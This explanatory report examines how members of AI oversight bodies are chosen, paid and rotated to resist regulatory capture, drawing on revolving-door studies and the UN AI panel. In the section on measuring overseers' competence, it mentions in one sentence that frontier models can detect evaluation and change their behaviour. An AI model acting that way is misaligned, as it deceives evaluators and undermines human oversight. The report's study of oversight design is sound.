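# Choosing and rotating the members of AI oversight bodies so that they resist capture

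## What AI overseers do, and what it means to capture them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Governments, international organisations and the companies themselves have set up bodies to check this work. An overseer is a person who sits on such a body or works for it. Overseers must know enough to judge systems that few outsiders have worked with, and be independent enough to tell a company, or a government that favours the company, something it does not want to hear. Regulators of banks, medicines and nuclear plants have struggled for decades to find people with both qualities, because the people who know an industry best have usually worked in it.

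### What the bodies can do

The bodies differ most in their powers. Some only advise. The scientific panels of the United Nations and the European Union, for instance, assess evidence and report on it. Others write standards and tests for companies to follow. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this and also evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, has a mandate to make companies report incidents or to enforce anything about those reports.

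Inspection goes further, because inspectors examine the model itself instead of relying on the company's description of it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release. A few bodies can block a product or fine its maker. The US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices that contain AI, can order recalls and withdraw a device from sale. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and rates accountability under the FDA's as strong, though the ratings are one analyst's judgement. The nearest equivalent for general-purpose models is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, attack them in tests and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers that do not comply.

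### What capture means

Capture is the steady shift of an oversight body away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it oversees or of another narrow group. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation* argued that industries as a rule obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry with political influence can use the state's power to coerce to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product, and fix prices.

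Stigler's best-known example was weight limits on trucks. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Those three factors accounted for about half the variation in limits between states. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket, an online magazine about competition and regulation, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

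Later scholars asked for better proof. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could refute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry.
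3. Show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Very little of the literature does this. One often-cited piece of evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, soon to be US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, since the commission would come round to "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, so it is not evidence of what the commission later did. They find the third step unproven even for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, although Stigler reported that it had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

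The wider definition above leaves out intent because a rule for choosing overseers also has to withstand drift that nobody planned. Requiring intent makes sense for a historian who wants to assign blame. Without that requirement, though, there is a greater risk of seeing capture wherever an industry is content.

Carpenter and Moss also grade capture by its effects. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with the regulation removed or completely replaced, and weak if the regulation still does more good than harm but less good than it could. In the closing chapter of the same volume, they suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is far rarer.

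The distinction matters for AI because some writers treat capture as a reason to have no special oversight. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that rules written for AI will end up serving large incumbents such as Google and Facebook, and that courts should apply the existing law of fraud, contract and injury instead. The capture part of that argument works if strong capture is the likely outcome, but if weak capture is more likely, choosing overseers better is worth more than abolishing special oversight. Companies can also capture regulation by getting rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive capture" and think most of the alarm in recent decades has been about it.

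### Three routes

The oldest explanation of capture is material reward, such as gifts, donations, a funded post or the prospect of a well-paid job later. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the economics with a model of three parties. A legislature wants to know a company's true costs, which the company knows and a regulator may discover. If the regulator discovers them and keeps quiet, the company keeps a profit that the legislature would have removed, so it can offer the regulator anything up to that profit for silence. To keep the regulator honest, the legislature must make an honest report worth more to the regulator than the company's largest possible payment, minus whatever is lost in hiding it. The same analysis fits an AI evaluator fairly well, with the dangers of an AI model as the hidden information instead of a company's costs. It suggests rewarding candour and making side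 payments harder to conceal.

A company can capture an overseer without paying them, by controlling the information they receive. An overseer who sees only the documents, tests and experts that a company supplies may honestly reach the company's conclusion. When Gary Gensler ran the US derivatives regulator, he said that 95 percent of his meetings were with banks and industry associations.

The law professor James Kwak is known for his work on "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's outlook without being bribed. He thinks regulators lean towards the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Engstrom (2013) describes the same process as a "creeping colonization of ideas". In 2009, for example, the New York branch of the US central bank asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine how it supervised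 banks. He reported that many of the people he heard from thought supervisors deferred too much to the banks and therefore pursued problems less forcefully. *Cultural capture among regulators* (Chesterfield, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) reviews 39 studies and derives 33 behavioural indicators for detecting cultural capture, which suggests there was little agreement before on how to measure it.

### What experts say about AI policy

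In 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues published *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the most direct study of these routes in AI. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February of that year with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence, asked for additions, and then asked which channels mattered most. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

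| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: deciding which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over researchers through money, computing power or posts | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
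| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Experts mentioned information and ideas far more often than money. One complained that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than was normal in the industry at the time. Another described executives who dismissed outside critics as out of date and praised "the builders" as the only people who understood the technology. If capture works mainly through agenda-setting, purely advisory bodies are worth capturing too, since they mostly set agendas.

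Most of the interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They usually worried that regulation would be too weak to work, or that there would be none. Only three talked about companies using rules to hurt competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

These numbers count mentions, and a channel that everyone mentions may still have little effect. The sample was small and not random, the prepared table will have steered the answers, and the interviews took place before any of the jurisdictions discussed was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. The study also leaves a gap on the choice of overseers, since no interviewee suggested that companies were then trying to achieve capture through the structure of governing institutions. The danger may be small, or it may be that few institutions in early 2024 had enough power to be worth capturing,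 and the study cannot show which.

### Capture by a government

Companies are most often suspected of capture, but the definition covers any narrow interest, and Carpenter and Moss accept that labour unions or activists could capture a regulator too. A government can capture an oversight body by using its power over that body to favour a national company or to prevent bad news about a technology it is promoting. Wei and colleagues heard that lobbyists in Europe appealed to national interest to obtain gentler rules for local AI firms, so corporate and government pressure can also combine.

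Kwak told ProMarket that he does not generally think a government can cause capture, partly because it has no interest of its own to pursue (he allowed that many scholars disagree) and partly because Americans hold government in low regard. The second reason applies only to cultural capture, because a minister who controls an overseer's budget, remit and reappointment does not need its admiration to capture it.

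CAISI shows how hard such cases are to judge. In 2025 the US government shifted its scope towards standards and innovation, and Mehta expects any duty to report safety problems to conflict with that orientation. But elected governments are entitled to set an agency's priorities, and a change of direction does not count as capture until someone shows that it served a narrow interest at the public's expense.

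### Where a body can be bent

Seven decisions determine who oversees whom, and each gives companies and governments a different way to exert influence. The pool is the set of people who meet the eligibility rules, and the appointer is whoever makes the final choice.

| Decision | Opening for a company | Opening for a government |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Press for recent frontier experience, which few outsiders have | Add loyalty or security conditions that the work does not need |
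| Who nominates | Promote friendly candidates through trade associations and funded institutes | Forward only the names that ministers like |
| Who chooses | Lobby the appointer, or act as appointer for its own board | Choose political allies |
| Who assigns tasks | Ask for a familiar inspector | Send a critic to a harmless file |
| How long members serve | Wait out a short term, or build a friendship over a long one | Make reappointment depend on good behaviour |
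| Who can remove them | Complain to a member's superiors | Dismiss at will, unless the law requires a stated cause |
| Where they go next | Offer a job | Offer promotion or another public post |

The removal of overseers deserves more attention than it usually gets. Carmen Segarra, a bank examiner at the New York Fed, secretly recorded a supervisor urging her to soften a finding about Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed dismissed her soon after she clashed with her superiors, and she sued, alleging that she was fired over the finding. Whether or not she was right, choosing overseers carefully does not protect them if a manager can dismiss them over one unwelcome report.

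The decisions also interact, because those trying to capture the body shift their pressure to whichever decision they can still influence. For example, if the pool contains only former company staff, even a fair lottery cannot select anyone else.

### Two tests, and how to measure them

Any selection method has to produce overseers who are competent and resist capture. Neither quality is easy to measure, and people often measure something simpler instead.

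Degrees and past jobs are a simple proxy for overseers' competence. Testers could measure it more directly by giving overseers a model with a known fault and counting how many find it, or by comparing their past judgements with what later happened. Competence also depends on what they are judging. Rost contrasts frontier AI with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. COMPAS predicts little better than untrained volunteers, and anyone with statistical training could assess it if its owner disclosed how it works. Recent frontier models, however, can detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so an overseer with full access may still get the wrong answer.

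Measuring resistance to capture requires comparing decisions. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning similar cases to overseers who differ in their company ties or in how they were chosen. The measure is whether overseers with ties are consistently more lenient, and whether their lenient decisions depart from some independent standard. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes the intent of the law as that standard. He concedes that society has not agreed on the warning signs of capture, and he doubts that universities can judge it neutrally, because they depend so heavily on corporate and government support. An absence of scandal is almost no evidence of resistance, and counts of meetings, shareholdings or job moves, though easier to collect, measure exposure to influence, which some people withstand.

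### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Kwak expects cultural capture where an industry looks like the future and its subject is very technical. Frontier AI fits both conditions, and knowledge of it is unusually concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, so an outsider cannot easily catch up by studying the models.

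Many of the researchers who remain outside the companies still receive money from them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Of those published between 2018 and 2022, 10 percent acknowledged industry funding, a share that peaked at 11 percent in 2020. That is a lower bound, because it counts only funding disclosed in acknowledgements and leaves out salaries and free computing power. Earlier research cited in the paper used a broader definition and found that 59 percent of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI, in top journals, had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. Other work it cites found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry.

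Most of these figures count models and papers, and nothing above directly shows how many of the few hundred or few thousand people able to assess a frontier model have no company ties. Some evidence suggests that the supply of independent assessors is improving. BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, a second-hand summary, reports that the number of AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent between 2022 and 2024 and that the new graduates are going into universities. Even if that is right, a new doctorate is not equivalent to experience of training a frontier model.

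An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared the situation to nuclear energy in the 1950s, when there were few credible authorities who worked outside the industry and would not want a job in it later. A body that bars everyone with a past or present tie to AI companies will have a small pool to choose from and may not be competent, but one that bars nobody will fill up with people who learned what they know, and much of how they think, inside those companies. Any workable rule has to admit some people with ties and then limit how much those ties can influence their work on the body.

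## How companies gain influence over overseers, and which rules limit it

The revolving door is the movement of people between an oversight body and the companies it oversees. Critics worry most about overseers leaving for industry, because an overseer who hopes for a job there has a reason to go easy on possible employers. A few researchers have tested this by matching officials' decisions to their later careers. Some found leniency, while others found unusual toughness, and the conditions behind each result matter when deciding which rules are worth having.

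### Patent examiners and their future employers

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked 1,023,669 patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that later hired some of those examiners. Most inventors apply through a law firm, and the examiner sees the firm's name on the correspondence cover sheet. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points when the average grant rate was 63 percent.

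A gap like this could have an innocent cause. Tabakovic and Wollmann write the examiner's decision as

y = θx + η + ε

where y is the protection granted, x is the examiner's wish to work at the firm, and η and ε together are the protection the examiner believes the firm deserves. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. The difficulty is that η can move together with x. An examiner who happens to see good applications from one firm may approve them on merit and later want to work there, which would produce the same gap with θ at zero.

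Several checks make that explanation unlikely. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. Examiners were also more lenient toward firms that never hired them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that did. In comparable estimates, the effect was 5.0 percentage points for these neighbours and 8.45 for the actual employer. Leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring heavily. Examiners who later left the office, unlike those who stayed, also favoured firms near the universities they had attended, which they had chosen before deciding any applications.

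The extra patents that examiners granted to future employers were also worse, with later patents citing them 21 to 27 percent less often. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this proves examiners and firms made a deal, because an unspoken norm would produce the same pattern. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the study shows that decisions shifted towards the firms' interests, but not that the firms intended to shift them.

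### Bank supervisors and the local economy

Overseers can also be lenient when they have no prospect of an industry job. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered US banks, usually every 12 or 18 months, and the banks do not choose whose turn it is. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare the ratings that both kinds of supervisor gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. Ratings run from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble).

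Federal supervisors made 62 percent of the downgrades and state supervisors 38 percent. A switch from a state to a federal supervisor worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the within-bank standard deviation, and the difference was largest for the management score, where examiners have the most discretion. State supervisors then partly reversed the federal downgrades by upgrading more often. The state supervisors' leniency probably did harm. A bank was 40 percent more likely to end up on the list of problem banks when the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, although Agarwal and colleagues caution that reading this as cause and effect requires further assumptions.

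In the 2013 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues found no support for capture by industry, which a 2012 version had listed among the explanations for leniency. States whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were stricter, and measures of state corruption did not predict leniency. The strongest predictor of leniency was local unemployment. A rise of one standard deviation made state supervisors about 50 percent more lenient relative to federal ones. They seem to have been protecting local jobs and lending. A national AI institute could be lenient for similar reasons towards a company that its government counts on for growth, and a ban on job moves would not prevent that.

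States that spent a larger share of their budget on training, or had more experienced examiners, were also closer to the federal standard. The number of examiners per bank made no detectable difference.

### Deference inside the New York Fed

Statistics on final decisions don't show what happened to a finding before the decision. David Beim's 2009 review of the New York Fed offers some evidence of this, because he interviewed dozens of its employees. According to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra’s Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*, he concluded that the bank's own culture was the greatest obstacle to supervising large institutions. Examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often pushed for a consensus that weakened individual findings. Beim told This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* that some of the most senior officers wanted him to remove the report's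 footnote about capture, but he kept it.

Beim recommended hiring outspoken experts and encouraging them to speak up. The New York Fed then hired many new examiners, including Carmen Segarra. Fortune's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reported that her secret recordings showed some of the obstacles Beim had described were still there almost three years later.

This is weaker evidence than the patent data. Beim had no comparison group, Segarra recorded one workplace from one side, and neither counted how many findings were softened. But it suggests that managers can soften an examiner's findings without dismissing anyone. If an oversight body kept each examiner's original finding on file next to the official one, outsiders could at least see the changes.

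### When the prospect of a job makes overseers stricter

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, loses many lawyers to private law firms. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 58 percent were still at the SEC, 31 percent had left for private law firms, and 11 percent had gone elsewhere. The researchers measured how tough enforcement was by the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

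SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise did not differ from their colleagues. The pattern was clearer among firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC, which tended to hire the lawyers who had been toughest on such clients. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm of median specialisation, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had won 28 percent more damages, and their cases were 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to include a charge against the chief executive.

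On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firm they joined already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts are more useful in both situations. The study also covers only what happened after the SEC filed a civil case, so it would not detect a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by dropping an investigation earlier. The SEC does not release data on people it investigated but never charged.

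deHaan and colleagues also looked at traffic in the other direction, in a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private law firms were neither softer nor tougher than the rest. That is mildly encouraging for bodies that must recruit from industry, although a law firm that defends companies is not the same as the company itself.

Evidence on bank regulators points the same way, though less firmly. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses 34,064 career histories from a professional networking site. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer regulators should leave for industry when enforcement is intense, but the study found that more did. Lucca and colleagues suggest that regulators learn rules during strict periods that banks then need help with, which gives regulators a different bad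 incentive, to favour complicated rules. They also say that data on worker flows cannot rule out favours in individual cases. A burst of enforcement could raise demand for former regulators regardless of what they had done in office.

Their data also show a worrying drop in retention. About 88 percent of people who began in bank regulation in 1988 stayed three years or more, but only 64 percent of those who began two decades later did, and the best educated left soonest.

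### What tips the balance

Cox and Thomas's *Revolving Elites* (2019) calls the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the effect varies by agency. The economic theory that deHaan and colleagues draw on suggests one reason, which is that the effect depends on what employers want from the officials they hire. Employers who want expertise will pay more for officials who have visibly mastered the work, so ambitious officials work harder and regulate more toughly. But if employers want influence with an official's former colleagues, they will pay for friendliness.

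The patent and SEC results fit this, although nobody has compared the two settings directly. Damages and criminal charges are public, so an SEC lawyer can build a reputation on them. A patent examiner's work is hard to notice among a million files, and supervisors mostly approve it without a close look. The employers' incentives also differ, since a defence firm loses little by hiring the lawyer who once beat its client, while a patent firm benefits directly from each patent an examiner grants it.

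Overseers also have less to lose by annoying the industry if they have good job prospects outside it. An article in ProMarket reports that SEC lawyers do not move to the firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders, even though the work is similar and can be very well paid. The employers competing for their skill in these cases are therefore all on the defence side.

Officials should tend to be tough on companies when results are public, there are many potential employers, and an official cannot quietly drop a matter. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions well. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that evaluators get access at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator who offends one has offended a large share of potential employers.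 An evaluator who decides not to follow up a worrying result may leave no record of that decision. But AI companies do want people who are good at finding dangerous flaws, and a well-known discovery helps an evaluator get hired. Evaluators are therefore most likely to be tough in the findings that get published but lenient in choosing what to test.

### Share bans, disclosure and recusal

A ban on owning shares addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, in which an overseer grows richer when the company does. None of the studies above tests such a ban, because the rewards they trace came through jobs. The case for one is still strong, since a shareholder has a stake in every decision about the company, not only those made shortly before a job offer. How much a ban hurts recruitment depends on what candidates own. Staff at AI companies receive much of their pay as stock, often in companies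 that are not publicly traded and sometimes on condition that they stay for years. Joining an oversight body may therefore mean giving up some of that stock or selling it at a bad time. The body can reduce these losses by giving new members time to sell and keeping them away from work on that company until they have. Scientists who sit on advisory panels part-time and keep their main jobs need a different arrangement.

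An overseer who discloses an interest still has it. Disclosure is mainly useful because it lets other people check whether those interests affect decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann could do their study because the patent office publishes who examined each application and where registered patent practitioners work. deHaan and colleagues could not study dropped investigations because nobody outside the SEC can see them. This suggests that an AI oversight body should publish its members' interests and its decisions, including decisions not to test something. Disclosure probably deters few recruits, though none of these studies measured that.

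Recusal means standing aside from a decision in which one has an interest. US federal law requires it while an official is negotiating for a job, as Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains. The patent evidence suggests that this starts too late. Examiners favoured neighbouring firms that never hired them, so much of the leniency went to firms they may never have negotiated with. A rule that covered every possible employer would leave an AI evaluator with almost nothing to evaluate. Even a rule limited to job negotiations may leave a small team without its only specialist on a company's models for months.

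### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars former members of an oversight body, for a set time after they leave, from working for the companies it oversaw. US federal law is milder. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments* describes restrictions that mostly limit contact with former colleagues. Former officials may never represent a private party on a specific matter they handled in government, and may not do so for two years on a wider range of matters. Senior officials also may not approach their old agency about its business for one year. Within these limits, they can take the job and advise the company behind the scenes. Such rules make former officials' contacts less valuable to companies but leave the value of their expertise mostly intact. That is roughly the right approach if officials are rewarded for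 leniency through their contacts.

The best evidence on these bans comes from the one-year ban on lobbying a former agency, which applies only above a certain salary. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined payroll records for 22 million federal employees and found a cluster of salaries just under the threshold, which suggests that some employees held their pay down to avoid the ban. According to ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), the regulators in that cluster pursued fewer enforcement actions and lowered the cost of complying with many rules. *Sorting for K Street* (Wirsching) found that congressional staff likewise took salaries below the threshold of a 2007 law that barred better-paid staff from lobbying their former employers for a year.

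Such a rule should depend on a person's job rather than their salary, because people can adjust their salaries to avoid a salary-based rule. Its drafters should also expect some selection bias in the evidence, since regulators who hold down their pay presumably care more than others about working in industry and might have been lenient under any rule.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used their findings in an economic model to estimate the effects of other policies. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* summarises the results: tighter restrictions would shrink the supply of people willing to work in government by only 0.14 percent, while removing every restriction would raise leniency by almost 3 percent and supply by 0.07 percent. If that is right, these rules drive away fewer recruits than opponents claim and prevent less leniency than supporters claim.

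The recruitment figure is the less reliable of the two for AI, because it averages over the whole federal workforce. Despite their results, Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a cooling-off period can keep talented people from joining, and that the hope of a later job may make examiners work harder. A year away from frontier models also hurts an engineer more than a year away from patent law hurts a lawyer, because the engineer's skills go out of date quickly. One way to reduce the deterrent is to keep paying people during the ban.

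### Pay and funding

Paying overseers more makes companies' job offers less tempting because it narrows the pay gap. In the patent office, examiners with two years' service earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while those who registered as patent attorneys could start at up to $160,000. A determined government could close a gap of that size. But none of these studies directly tests a pay rise, and the banking results suggest that some of the money would be better spent on training. Higher pay is also the only measure here that should attract recruits rather than deter them. It costs public money, though, and can cause resentment among other civil servants whose pay doesn't rise.

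Independent funding protects the whole oversight body, while the other rules apply to individual members. A regulator funded by fees from the companies it oversees may hesitate to drive away the largest payers. State bank supervisors charge fees that rise with a bank's size, while the federal supervisors in the study by Agarwal and colleagues charge nothing for examinations. State leniency was about 30 percent greater for banks one standard deviation larger. Fees may explain this, but larger banks also employ more people, are harder to understand, and can more easily move to another regulator, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

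In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokers with money from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues object that companies paying for their own evaluation resembles the credit-rating system that lost public trust in 2008. They would let companies fund shared testing tools, but want the work of defining "safe" and "tested" funded entirely from outside the industry. They also want companies to commit money and model access together for several years, so that neither can be quietly withdrawn. Public funding carries a risk too, because a government can cut the budget of a body that embarrasses it.

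### Pay and job moves in AI

The pay gap in AI is far wider than the one in the patent office. The main US civil service pay scale topped out at $195,200 in 2025. That December, The Wall Street Journal reported that stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has had more freedom over pay than most public bodies, advertised research posts at up to about £145,000. That is generous for a government job but a small fraction of what a frontier company can offer. No plausible public pay scale will match these sums, though higher pay can help keep people who already prefer public work.

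People have moved both ways between AI companies and government AI institutes. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic that year. The UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. These moves are not evidence that anyone was lenient, and the institutes could hardly have tested frontier models without people who had worked on them. A study like the one on patents would need thousands of comparable decisions, and AI institutes assess too few models for that. Researchers probably won't be able to show statistically for years whether AI evaluators favour future employers, so the rules have to rest on evidence from other fields.

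Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession, with stable careers, scholarships that students repay through public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop it from being a "waystation" to company jobs. This addresses the one-sided job market more directly than a ban does. If evaluators could build a career across governments, universities and nonprofit testing organisations, being turned down for a job at one AI company would matter much less to them. The profession will take years to build, and the conflict-of-interest rules could drive people away before those careers exist.

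Some pressure on AI institutes acts on the institution rather than on individuals. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the early US, UK and Japanese institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers, whose close relationship with industry had been productive but might affect their impartiality. An institute that cannot demand access to a model has to stay on good terms with the company that provides it. Even staff who own no shares, want no job in industry and earn excellent salaries would therefore have a reason to word a report gently, and only a legal right of access would remove that reason.

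## Panels of experts chosen by open call

In an open call, a public body publishes criteria, lets anyone apply, and picks from the applicants. Two panels formed this way began work on AI in 2026, one for the United Nations and one for the European Union. Both only advise, but the people they advise can write rules or fine companies. An open call widens the pool because applicants don't need a patron. But officials still decide what counts as expertise and who reaches the shortlist, and those decisions provide much of the opportunity to influence a panel.

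### How the UN filled 40 seats

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes a yearly assessment of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. Its founding text is resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Members serve for three years, in a personal capacity, and reach the panel in four steps:

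1. The Secretary-General publishes criteria and opens a call. Governments may nominate people, and he must give their nominations "due consideration".
2. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality.
3. The Secretary-General recommends a list of 40. No more than two people on it may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
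4. The General Assembly appoints them.

Negotiators made these rules stricter over successive drafts. An early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and had no limit on nationality. A later draft from the United Nations (2025) added the nationality limit. The final text added the limit on affiliation and made disclosure compulsory.

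The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It required a form and a CV of up to three pages, and listed fields from machine learning to ethics and international law. The post is unpaid, which favours people whose employers will give them the time. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 applications arrived from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. Newsday reported that three UN bodies then reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which handles the UN's digital policy.

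In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the Secretary-General's list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

### The American and Ukrainian objections

The United States objected mainly to the panel's existence. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the US delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should keep to its core work on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also told the Assembly that her government would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The United States also complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to Newsday.

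That complaint has some force. The UN published its criteria, the number of applicants and the names of those chosen. But its FAQ explains how 2,600 applications became 40 names in only a sentence or two about merit and balance, with no scores, stages or shortlist. A rejected applicant could not tell whether the reviewers had found someone better qualified or had needed someone from another region. Outsiders also could not tell whether a government had quietly campaigned for a candidate.

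Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against him without voting against the other 39, and it abstained.

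When the Assembly votes once on a whole list, governments can't reject individual scientists who have annoyed them or undo the Secretary-General's balance of regions and disciplines. But the Assembly's approval of any particular member becomes a formality, and in practice the Secretary-General and the offices that advise him choose the members.

The limit of two members per nationality is a cruder but probably more reliable protection, because nobody can argue about whether it has been met. It keeps any country's nationals to 5 percent of the panel, and the United States and China have two members each. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger over inclusion* warned that the limits could shut out world-class talent. This is a real drawback for frontier AI, because most of the companies and many of the people who understand their models are in the United States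 and China.

### Company ties, donors and disclosure

No rule bars AI company staff from the UN panel. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a large US technology company. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that governments broadly agreed the panel should be independent of big technology companies, though they argued over how independent it should be of governments. But the resolution they adopted relies on disclosure and the limit on affiliation, which allows two people from each company.

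The panel published its first report in July 2026. A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report gave little information about the panel's donors beyond their names. The donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. The report gave no amounts or conditions for the donations, and it included no declarations of individual members' interests. The public therefore could not see the interests that candidates had been required to disclose to the UN.

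Tucker and colleagues say that this is not evidence of capture. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism comes from someone who wanted it to exist. They also ask why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the harms of existing systems, noting that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The members may be right about what matters most. But the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence, and if a panel doesn't explain how it ranks topics, readers can't tell whether its priorities reflect judgement or habit.

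The UN appears not to have published a direct reply. Its FAQ, which predates the criticism, says that members' service in a personal capacity and compulsory disclosure help keep the panel impartial, but it does not address the point about publication. The FAQ partly answers another of the critics' questions, whether governments can filter what the panel writes. The UN does not review or approve the findings, and the resolution gives governments no vote on the text. By contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line.

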